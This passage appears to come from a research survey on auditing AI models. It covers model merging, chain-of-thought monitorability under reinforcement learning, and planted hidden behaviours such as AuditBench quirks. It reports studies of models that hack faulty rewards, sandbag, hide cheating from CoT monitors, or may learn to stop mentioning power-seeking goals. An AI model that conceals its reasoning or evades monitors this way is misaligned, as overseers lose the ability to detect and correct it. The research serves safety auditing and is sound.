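Yet the separate shifts, not the non-additive part $I$, caused merges to fail. When merging had destroyed a model's ability to write code, Zhu removed $I$ from the activations, and the score didn't recover. The same thing happens in the two-model example above, where the shifts add perfectly and the probe still gets worse.

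A common way to measure interference is to compare the merged model's next-token probabilities with the additive prediction, then divide the discrepancy by the average effect of the separate updates. In the collapsed merges, four merging methods differed by 0.6 to 0.9 in how well they preserved behaviour, but by no more than 0.015 on this measure when Zhu used the same reference for all of them. The distance between the merged and fine-tuned models' internal activations, a measure much like the one Yang, Shen and colleagues use, ranked the methods by preserved behaviour correctly or almost correctly, and did so again in a 7-billion-parameter model. With only four methods to rank, this is modest evidence that auditors benefit from access to activations.

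The output measure also depends on how the auditor formats the prompt. When Zhu wrapped the same coding prompts in a standard instruction template, measured interference fell about twentyfold. The measure divides the absolute discrepancy by the separate updates' effects on the output, and the template made those effects about 13 times larger without shrinking the discrepancy.

### Attention heads before and after a merge

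Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, come closest to comparing circuits before and after a merge. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm and another to refuse adversarial requests. The first graded 77.0% of prompts correctly, and the second refused 88.0% of attacks. They then merged the two models using four methods, weighting both models equally. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of attacks, but none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly.

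The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, so they didn't directly oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times longer in every layer, partly because the refusal model's training set was much larger. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on a set the same size as the grader's, three of the four merges still graded at most 10.5% of prompts correctly, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the loss of grading ability.

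Choudhary and colleagues also searched each model for a small set of attention heads sufficient to maintain its performance. The grader's set had 76 of its 104 heads, and the merged models' sets included 49% to 65% of those 76. This overlap is about what chance would produce, because the merged models' sets had 54 to 66 heads, and random sets of those sizes would include 52% to 63% of the grader's. They conclude that a head can stay in place while its function is lost, but the overlap is weak evidence that the circuit stayed in place. The search can also return different sets for the same model, and they report only one set for each.

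The low accuracy also does not prove that the merged models no longer represented how harmful a prompt was. Guessing among four grades would score about 25% if the grades were equally common. The merged models probably refused many prompts instead of grading them. A probe for the level of harm, fitted to the merged models' activations, would show whether the information was still there.

### Behaviours that merging dilutes or preserves

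Zhou and Rodolà (2026) show in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* that an audit of one component may not hold for the merged model, depending on what the component is merged with. They used LoRA adapters trained to give bad medical or financial advice, which also make a model broadly misaligned, meaning that it gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Merging the medical and financial adapters preserved 83% to 96% of this broad misalignment at every mixture tested, but only about 1% remained when they mixed the medical adapter equally with a harmless one of matched size.

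The narrow behaviour faded more slowly than the broad misalignment. In Qwen2.5-14B, a mixture with 40% of the harmless adapter kept 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the bad medical advice. A developer who tested the merged model only with general questions might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

These tests measure behaviour, and the activations may be more informative. By the additive rule, an equal mixture should keep about half of the medical adapter's shift, even though almost all of the broad misalignment has gone. A probe might detect that shift, but Zhou and Rodolà didn't test one.

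They also tried to merge auditing tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When the other model had learned to conceal a secret word, an oracle trained on two kinds of question extracted it 23.7% of the time. Oracles trained on only one kind extracted it at most 9.5% of the time, and merges of those oracles at most 12.6%. For Qwen3-8B, the best weighted sum of the two single-task updates reproduced only 37% of the squared length of the joint update, so no such merge could recover most of what joint training had added.

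Whether a model keeps its ordinary accuracy after a merge also depends on which model it is merged with. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 190 pairs of image models and five merging methods. The properties that predicted success varied with the method, though similarity between the two models' gradients was the most consistent predictor. A developer therefore can't certify a model as safe to merge with every other model.

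### Which ancestor to compare with

In model diffing, an examiner looks for what changed by comparing a model's internals with those of a related reference model. For a fine-tuned model, the natural reference is its base. A merged model has a base and several parents, and each comparison shows something different. With two parents and equal weights,

$$\theta_m-\theta_0=\tfrac12(\tau_A+\tau_B),\qquad \theta_m-\theta_A=\tfrac12(\tau_B-\tau_A).$$

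Any component that both task vectors share cancels when the merged model is compared with a parent. The table shows what an examiner would find, to the extent that the additive rule holds.

| Reference | A change both parents share | A change only parent B has |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Visible at full strength | Visible at half strength |
| Parent A | Invisible | Visible at half strength |
| Parent B | Invisible | Looks half removed |

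Comparing the merged model with either parent could therefore miss the broad misalignment that the medical and financial adapters share, which is also what merging preserves best. Comparing it with the base model avoids this problem but mixes the changes from all the parents, and the additive rule is least reliable when the models are that far apart. *SE-Merging* (2025) found that, on inputs from a given task, the merged model's representations clustered with those of the model fine-tuned on that task, so the closest ancestor may change from one prompt to the next.

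An examiner who has all the ancestors can compare the merged model with each of them and with Zhu's additive prediction, $h_A+h_B-h_0$. For a merge with weights of one half, $h_A$ and $h_B$ must come from the base model with half of each task vector added, not from the parents themselves. Any difference from that prediction arose from the combination. This comparison could matter for audits that use diffing to search for hidden behaviours, but it requires the weights of every parent, which a developer who downloaded only the merged model may not have.

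### The missing study of features and circuits

Almost no studies have measured SAE features or circuits before and after merging several models. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) uses SAEs to merge weights, not to study how a merge changes the features. The survey by Khan and colleagues links merging with interpretability mainly through what merging can teach researchers about how networks store information.

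Such a study would start with the base model, two parents and merges at several mixing weights. A model trained on both parents' data would help separate the effects of merging from those of learning two tasks at once. Researchers could train one SAE on activations from all these models, so that each feature keeps the same meaning, and repeat the training with several seeds. On identical text, they would compare each feature's activation in the merged model with its activation in the base model and both parents, and with the additive prediction. They could count the features that survived, weakened, disappeared or arose only in the merge.

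To compare circuits, researchers would choose tasks that both a parent and the merged model can do and find the components each model needs. They would then compare the overlap between the two sets with the overlap between repeated searches on one model, and with the overlap expected by chance. They would also need to copy activations from the parent into the merged model to check that components in the same position still do the same job.

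## Whether written reasoning stays informative under reinforcement learning

Probes, features and circuits all require access to a model's activations. An auditor who can only read text may still see the model's chain of thought (CoT), which reinforcement learning shapes more than any other stage of training. Reinforcement learning tends to change a model's internals less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, but the model may still stop writing down what an auditor needs to know.

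### What monitorability requires

A CoT is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, and legible if its reader can understand it. Monitorability depends on both but doesn't require complete faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that works through a long multiplication and uses the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its CoT isn't completely faithful, but a monitor that knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow the calculation.

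Guan, Wang and colleagues note in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a faithful CoT in French is useless to a monitor that doesn't understand French. A CoT can also be legible without being faithful or monitorable. In one experiment described below, models wrote about keeping to a word limit and then produced answers up to three times the limit.

Because monitorability depends on the reader, two scores are comparable only if they come from the same monitor. Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, mostly used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. Their score is

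$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}.$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without the property that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

A more common measure is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases the monitor catches. It is a poor way to compare checkpoints, because it changes when the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a monitor always catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest work. Between two checkpoints, the model's rate of cheating falls from 50% to 5%:

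| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating attempts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cheating attempts flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Honest attempts | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Honest attempts flagged | 50 | 95 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| TPR × TNR | 0.855 | 0.855 |

A developer who tracked F1 would conclude that the CoT had become much less informative, although the model had only become more honest. F1 can also be too high. A monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95 if 90% of attempts involve cheating. The product, however, doesn't reflect the share of alarms that are false, which matters in live use because an operator has to investigate every alarm. At the later checkpoint, 95 of the 185 alarms are false.

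Some properties are hard to label. If a prompt hints that the answer is D and the model answers D, that answer alone doesn't show whether the hint caused it. Guan and colleagues therefore run the same question many times with and without the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%, so a monitor that flags 71% of them receives the maximum score for true positive rate.

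*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule gives only an upper limit on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor detects. If the monitor in the example flags 60% of the hinted answers, the rule gives a detection rate of 0.60/0.71, or 85%. But if those flags include every answer that the model would have given without the hint, the monitor caught only 43% of the hint-caused answers. The upper and lower limits are equal when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint.

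### How ordinary training could make reasoning less informative

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each prompt $q$, and each attempt consists of reasoning $c$ and an output $o$. Training then adjusts the weights in the direction

$$A\,\nabla\log\pi(c,o\mid q)=A\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid q)+A\,\nabla\log\pi(o\mid q,c),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text and $A$ is how much better the attempt scored than the average attempt at that prompt. If an attempt scores well, its reasoning becomes more probable along with its output, even if the grader never saw the reasoning. A model that writes "let's cheat" and gets a high score isn't penalised for the admission. But neither does it gain anything by including information that only a monitor would want.

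In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues listed ways written reasoning could become less informative. If developers greatly scale up training on outcomes alone, human-written text has less influence on how the model reasons. Earlier language models trained on outcomes sometimes drifted away from legible English. Process supervision that rewards short reasoning might teach the model to leave out steps it can do without writing them down.

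Rewarding only the output can still affect the CoT, because the same weights produce both. A model that learns to write agreeable answers may start to write agreeable reasoning too. If human raters see the CoT, it may influence their ratings, and training may then reward reasoning that raters like. A developer who uses a CoT monitor to find and fix exploitable tasks may also, over several training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't detect.

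In the last route, a grader that should see only the output also sees the reasoning by mistake. The score $A$ then depends on $c$, so the model can raise it by changing what it writes in its reasoning. This has the same effect on training as supervising the reasoning deliberately.

Reinforcement learning could also make a CoT more informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that training in effect searches for reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, and that such reasoning should contain information about that answer. Researchers have to measure which effect is stronger.

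### OpenAI's large training runs

Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations and applied them to checkpoints from two of OpenAI's training runs, early versions of the reasoning model o3 and the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Some evaluations add a hint or other influence to the prompt. Others use mathematics and physics problems with few known solutions, and check whether the monitor can find one of those solutions in the CoT. The rest look at behaviour that can be identified from the result. For example, a model that passes the tests on an impossible coding task must have cheated.

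In both runs, average monitorability rose considerably at the start and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip in the middle of the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. Monitorability tended to rise and fall with the length of the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't materially reduce monitorability at this scale. In its summary, OpenAI calls the runs "only two datapoints" and leaves open whether much larger runs would differ.

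The average hides declines on three of the simpler evaluations during the o3 run. Two of these used multiple-choice science and mathematics questions with hints, and their scores fell as the model's reasoning on those questions got shorter. The third tested for sandbagging, or deliberately answering badly. Its prompt told the model that it wouldn't be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of dangerous weapons, and the monitor had to detect whether this had made the model answer wrongly.

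The decline on the sandbagging test turned out to be an artefact. By that stage of training, the model had almost stopped sandbagging. For each question, Guan and colleagues compared 30 answers given with the threat and 30 without it, and kept the questions on which the threat seemed to increase wrong answers. Even if the threat has no effect, about half the questions pass this check by chance. The monitor therefore scored low for missing sandbagging that hadn't happened. The corrected version uses 60% of the answers to select questions and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. From about step 600, too few questions qualify to report a score.

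To test whether the evaluations could detect a real decline, Guan and colleagues trained a smaller model, about the size of o4-mini, with a reward for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score fell sharply, mostly because the CoT became very short. Late in training, the CoT was sometimes a single filler word, such as "Weasel". They penalised another model only for mentioning any of three topics, one of which was cheating, and just one of the 13 evaluations showed a decline. The suite can therefore detect a general loss of information but may miss a narrow one. They suspect that the narrow penalty had little effect because the three topics rarely came up in training.

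### Whether longer reasoning is better

When OpenAI ran the same model at higher reasoning effort, its chain of thought (CoT) got longer and its monitorability usually rose. A monitor that saw only the CoT also did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

OpenAI then trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, and used reinforcement learning on the same tasks for each. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computation and sometimes slightly reduces ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

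Training a model to reason briefly seems to do moderate harm. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for 200 steps with a penalty on long reasoning, applied only to correct answers. On difficult science questions, the average CoT shrank by two thirds, from 71 sentences to 24. A judge model rated how completely and clearly each CoT explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average rating fell by only 8%, from 3.79 to 3.48. This measure differs from OpenAI's, and a judge may give a high rating to a tidy explanation that omits what an auditor is looking for.

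Limiting response length during training can make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different maximum response lengths. Average monitorability was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, although the longer limits gave slightly better performance. The paper suggests that longer limits encourage repetitive reasoning that is harder to follow.

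This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI compared one model at different levels of effort after training, while Xiong and colleagues compared models that learned to reason under different limits. A model may need enough room to write down the relevant considerations, but training it with more room doesn't ensure that it uses the room for them.

### Gains that depend on the training data

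Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the early rise in monitorability happens with any training data. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-4B for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, or instructions with checkable requirements, and on mixtures of these. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. The table gives the change in monitorability averaged over both models. The early gain is the highest score in the first 300 steps minus the score before training, and the later gain is the change from that peak.

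| Training data | Early gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instructions only | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instructions | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code only | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics only | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains look larger than they are, because the highest of several noisy scores usually exceeds the starting score even if nothing has changed. The differences between rows are more informative. Instruction data gave the largest early gain, and scores kept improving for longest with the full mixture. Science training had the smallest effect on average, and in Qwen3-4B it clearly reduced monitorability on code and sandbagging.

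Adding instruction data later in training also raised monitorability. Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and then for 600 steps on instruction data. Peak monitorability was 0.64 in Qwen3-4B and 0.57 in the smaller model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 in models trained without instruction data. Part of the gain may come from the extra training, since the comparison models were trained for only 800 steps.

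Monitorability also depended on the difficulty of the training problems. The small model's average monitorability was 0.39 after 400 steps on mathematics problems it often solved, and 0.21 after training on problems it rarely solved. When successes are rare, training has little to reinforce. Monitorability didn't reliably increase with ability, and on some kinds of test the two moved in opposite directions.

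Xiong and colleagues warn that these gains may give a "false sense of monitorability". Checkpoints with higher scores tended to attend more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and less to the reasoning while answering. Most of the tests add a hint to the prompt. A model that attends more to the prompt is more likely to mention the hint, so its score could rise even if its reasoning has no more influence on its answer than before.

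One test of whether the gains in monitorability were real was to change the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought (CoT) and measure whether the final answer changed with it. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that scored well on this test usually also had high monitorability, which suggests that the gains were real. The relationship was less consistent in the smaller model, especially on general knowledge.

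### When the reward doesn't match the instructions

In both of these studies, the monitor mostly looks for something that is in the prompt or that the model has to work out. Reward can also teach a model a habit that no prompt mentions. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) examines whether such a habit shows up in the CoT.

They trained three open models, with about 20 to 120 billion parameters, on three tasks. For each task they trained one version with a reward that matched the instructions and another with a reward that didn't:

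- **Length.** The prompt sets a maximum number of words, but the faulty reward favours answers that exceed it.
- **Judging.** The model scores two responses that people liked equally, one labelled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's. The faulty reward favours Gemini.
- **Coding.** The prompt requests a correct program, but the faulty reward favours programs that pass some tests and fail others.

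A monitor then read the instructions, the prompt and the CoT, and predicted whether the model was pursuing a different goal. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Task | Wrong behaviour: correct reward | Wrong behaviour: faulty reward | TPR × TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward. In the length task, the models discussed how to stay within the limit and then exceeded it. In the coding task, some runs ended with chains of thought (CoTs) as short as "Output code", while others still included a draft program that the monitor could check. A weaker monitor did only slightly worse overall, which suggests the CoTs contained little for a better monitor to find.

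This can happen even when the instructions and the reward don't contradict each other. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, average monitorability in the length task was 0.19, almost the same as before. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, whose score rose from 0.23 to 0.37. It listed many topics to cover, so the monitor could guess that the answer would be long.

These experiments mainly show that a model can learn a bad habit without ever describing it. "Degrades" is not quite the right word for most of the results. In the length and judging tasks, models trained with the correct reward never showed the wrong behaviour, so there was no earlier detection rate that could have fallen. The clearest loss of information was in the coding runs where the CoT collapsed.

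These findings are compatible with OpenAI's. Cheating on an impossible coding task takes some planning, which the model may have to write down, while preferring Gemini or writing too much takes almost none. In a similar case from OpenAI's suite, a model only has to claim that it completed a task after its tools failed, and some of these lies also left no trace in the CoT. A steady average over 13 evaluations therefore gives little assurance about a simple habit that none of them tests. The studies also differ greatly in scale, since Yan and Hewitt trained small LoRA adapters for at most 800 steps.

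An auditor should therefore ask what the model was rewarded for as well as how much reinforcement learning it had. Faulty rewards are common because developers can't check every aspect of a complex task. But Yan and Hewitt made their reward consistently wrong, and one that is only occasionally wrong may have a weaker effect.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

The clearest real cases of unintended pressure on reasoning come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its reinforcement learning graders could see the chain of thought of the models they graded. It found the error after building a system to detect such exposure and scanning past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the faulty grader scored 1.5% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 Instant.

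OpenAI gave an early draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which assessed them in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, OpenAI compared the scores graders gave with and without access to the chain of thought and found no easily measurable difference. The models' monitorability also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on monitorability, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

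OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately exposed the CoT to graders. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had, and they didn't produce the changes in reasoning that OpenAI was testing for.

Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the error had caused. It largely agreed with OpenAI that the training probably did no serious damage. These tests could still miss small or very specific effects. For example, graders with slightly different prompts might disagree about 3% of the time anyway, so the comparison could miss a 1% effect of seeing the CoT.

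Redwood Research's review describes how a small effect could matter. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only then. The lower scores would affect 0.1% of 1.5% of all attempts, or 15 in a million (the review gives a figure ten times as high). But the review estimates that the whole run may have used ten trillion tokens, so those attempts could contain 150 million tokens. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, while its reasoning on everything else stayed the same.

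When OpenAI penalised a model for mentioning three topics, 12 of the 13 evaluations showed no decline in monitorability. A steady monitorability score is therefore good evidence against a general loss of information, but weak evidence that the model still mentions a particular rare subject. Redwood Research estimates about a 3% chance that the training suppressed signs of power-seeking or similar goals. OpenAI staff told Redwood that this was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

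Even in that scenario, a monitor would probably catch a model planning something harmful, because planning would require reasoning about the action. But researchers would lose the earlier warning they get when a model mentions a worrying goal before acting on it. The problem might also spread to new models, since developers sometimes train them on the outputs of old ones.

The exposure at Anthropic was larger. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the CoT to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's CoT had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether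 to prevent this.

The damage depends on both the share of episodes exposed and how strongly the graders reacted to what they saw. Redwood Research says that the incident significantly reduces its confidence in the models' CoTs, but it cites no grader comparison like OpenAI's. It notes that Anthropic relied little on monitorability when assessing the models' risks. Redwood also suspects that the incidents aren't the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. A more important cause may be that Anthropic's models don't clearly separate reasoning from output, so rewards for the output affect both.

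The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from the reward. OpenAI later disclosed that reasoning had been exposed to the reward. Even well-informed outsiders had not been able to tell this from the models' behaviour.

### Training a model to be monitorable

If ordinary training can make a CoT less informative, developers could add a training stage to make it informative again. Yan and Hewitt do this by telling the model what its reward favours. After a first training run, another language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and writes several descriptions of the reward. The researchers keep the description that most increases an untrained model's score. They then repeat the training with this description added to the prompt in half of the attempts, but update the model as if the description were absent. The model learns to state the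 goal even when the description is not in its prompt.

The monitor then flagged 85% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward, up from 18%. Average monitorability rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and from 0.17 to 0.59 when the monitor only had to identify which reward the model was trained with. But false alarms also increased for models trained with the correct reward, especially in the judging task. The models still exploited the faulty reward 79% of the time, compared with 87% before. One coding model wrote that it needed to produce a buggy solution, which made the problem visible but didn't fix it.

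Anwar and colleagues don't need a description of the reward. Their method favours reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For each prompt they sample $n$ attempts and give attempt $i$ the reward

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid q,c_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid q,c_k)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. Suppose there are two attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other attempt's reasoning. The average is 0.5, so the bracket is $\log(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.47. If the output were equally likely after either CoT, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would reveal nothing about what the model was going to do.

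The training concentrates on the least informative CoTs and limits how much the model can change which outputs follow a given CoT, which discourages it from inventing a private code. For the model that had learned to reason briefly, the method restored 56% of the lost rating on science questions and kept 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it restored only 24% of the lost rating.

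They also repaired a coding model that earlier training had taught to conceal its cheating. The share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. A model rewarded simply for longer reasoning wrote about as much, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating, so length doesn't explain the gain. The repaired model also cheated less, with the rate falling from 86% to 27%, so much of the improvement came from better behaviour, and the remaining cheating was easier to detect.

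Fu and colleagues trained models to say how something in the prompt had influenced them. They used three training methods on each of three models and scored each result with three monitors. Monitorability rose in all 27 combinations by OpenAI's generous count, and in 26 by a stricter count based on the lower limit. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 31 points out of 100.

All three approaches face the same objection. A CoT is useful as evidence partly because nobody has trained it to look informative. Once developers reward a model for writing things that monitors can use, a high score may show only that the model has learned to write such things. OpenAI tries to avoid strong pressure on its models' CoTs for a similar reason.

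The objection applies most directly to Fu and colleagues' reinforcement learning. The model gets 4 points if it does what the added text encourages and its CoT cites that text as a reason. It loses 2 points if it does only one of these and gets nothing if it does neither. In tasks that encourage deception, a model therefore earns more by deceiving and citing the text than by staying honest. Fu and colleagues say their gains don't establish that the CoTs became more faithful. They also tested only influences in the prompt, so the model might not acknowledge other kinds of influence.

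In one example, the model was asked how to advertise a privacy app that secretly collected user data, and told that downloads might suffer if the advertisement didn't mention privacy. The original model wrote that it must refuse to deceive anyone, then recommended advertising the app's privacy. After training, the model cited the pressure for downloads as the reason in its CoT, and all three monitors detected this every time. The new CoT matches the answer better, but the advice is just as dishonest.

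Anwar and colleagues have a better defence because their method uses no monitor or labels, so the model can't learn to satisfy a particular monitor's criteria. They also checked for an obvious shortcut, copying the final answer into the CoT, and found that removing the copies hardly changed the scores. They then cut CoTs short to measure how much the reasoning influenced the output. The influence had increased in two settings, including the coding task, but not on three benchmarks of harmful requests.

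On those benchmarks, Anwar and colleagues also used a linear probe on the model's activations at points within the CoT to predict whether the model would go on to give an unsafe answer. The probe's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 71% to 80% on HarmBench after the training, although the CoTs had become shorter. It rose by three and five points on the other two benchmarks. This is some evidence that the training did more than teach the model to please a reader, but the probe isn't a fully independent check, because the activations depend on the text that the training changed. Anwar and colleagues haven't yet established whether the gains would survive another round of ordinary reinforcement learning.

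## How the training method changes whether a hidden behaviour can be found

An audit can fail even when its tools work, because the examiner may look in the wrong place or misread the results. The most direct test of auditability therefore measures the whole search. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model, give the model to an examiner who doesn't know what they planted, and count how often the examiner finds it. By planting the same behaviour with several training methods and keeping the examiner and tools the same, they can measure how much the training method affects that rate. A human examiner who has learned the answer can't repeat the test, so recent studies use language models as examiners.

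### The trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a dataset that contains little else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this makes the behaviour unusually easy to find. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts $x_i$, unrelated to the planted behaviour, through each model before and after fine-tuning. They then averaged the change in a middle layer's activation at each of the first five tokens:

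$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right).$$

Averaging the changes mostly cancels those that depend on the particular text, leaving a constant shift that the model adds whatever the input. In a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, this shift translated into words such as "culinary". Adding more of the shift while the model wrote made it respond to a request for a joke with text about a cake-baking method.

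Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent based on GPT-5 that received this information identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models with up to five prompts. The best agent without it identified the aim in only 39%, even with up to 50 prompts.

The researchers attribute the shift to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring text about cakes, whatever the input. When they removed the shift, the loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two of them. Mixing in unrelated text makes this constant bias less useful, and as little as one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of unrelated text and text about the planted facts, no agent averaged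 more than 2 on a five-point scale.

However, the mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces may have become harder to read partly because there was less to find. Minder and colleagues also found little or no trace after broad chat training, which suggests that tests on narrowly fine-tuned models make auditing tools look better than they are.

### AuditBench and its easy models

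The 56 models in AuditBench cover 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an AI called PRISM-4 displayed it. To train the models not to disclose the behaviour, they used either SFT on evasive answers or KTO, which also penalises answers that reveal it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the behaviour each time.

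On average across the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of investigations of the document-trained models with SFT and 22.2% of investigations of the conversation-trained models with KTO. Developers don't ordinarily train models to hide things, so the difference between training on documents and on conversations is more relevant to routine training. Among the models with SFT, tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models but left it at about 34% on the conversation-trained models.

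Document-trained models may be easier to audit partly because they repeat their training text. The most successful tool gave a model varied openings without chat formatting and let it continue the text. With it, the agent found 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models with SFT. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports a similar leak in smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as a documented fact. Roughly one completion in 32 therefore revealed the behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt.

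Arcadia Alignment also argues that planting behaviours damages models more generally, but several commenters dispute this. An AuditBench developer pointed out that the main results come from the Llama versions, and that the Qwen versions' reasoning probably broke because the team had trained them without reasoning. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, but agreed that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a hard auditing test.

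AuditBench is also limited as a comparison of training methods because its models don't all show their behaviours equally strongly. A method may seem to make a behaviour harder to find when it has only produced a weaker version of it.

### Planting a behaviour at a fixed strength

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, released in July 2026 and expanded in October, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues controlled for this. They planted three harmless quirks in two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The quirks are a preference for Italian food, a habit of bringing up submarines in discussions of military subjects, and a set of false beliefs about baking, such as that cakes need an oven at 450°F.

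Six of the seven training methods fine-tune a finished model on one of three kinds of data: demonstrations of the quirk, documents that describe it indirectly, or pairs of answers in which the preferred answer shows the quirk. Each kind is used both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

The seventh method, integrated preference training, is closer to how a production model might pick up a habit. OLMo's developers have published the 378,301 pairs of answers used in its preference-training stage. Szablewski and colleagues rewrote or added pairs so that up to 2.5% of the data carried the quirk, then reran the whole stage. For Gemma, whose original data isn't public, they added a preference-training stage based on the OLMo data.

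Training each of three quirks into two base models with seven methods gives 42 models. Another 14 are versions of the OLMo baking models with the training data in a different order, and five use newly generated examples in place of the original submarine data, for a total of 61.

To make the comparison fair, they measured each model's quirk expression rate (QER):

$$\text{QER}=\frac{\text{responses that show the quirk}}{\text{responses to prompts that should trigger it}}.$$

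They used 435 such prompts for each quirk and adjusted the learning rate and length of training until the methods produced the quirk at similar rates. In the main comparison, the models showed the baking quirk in 23–32% of relevant answers, the food quirk in 9–15% and the submarine quirk in 72–81%. The original models' rates were about 3%, 3% and 15–21%, respectively. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared at most 1% of the time.

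An examiner who saw only ordinary outputs rarely guessed the quirk. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents were an exception, so the researchers left document-trained submarine models out of the main results.

They then looked for the quirks with four techniques:

- **Activation oracle.** The oracle describes the activations in words.
- **Steering.** The researchers add the change in activations to the model while it writes, and an examiner compares the results with its normal writing.
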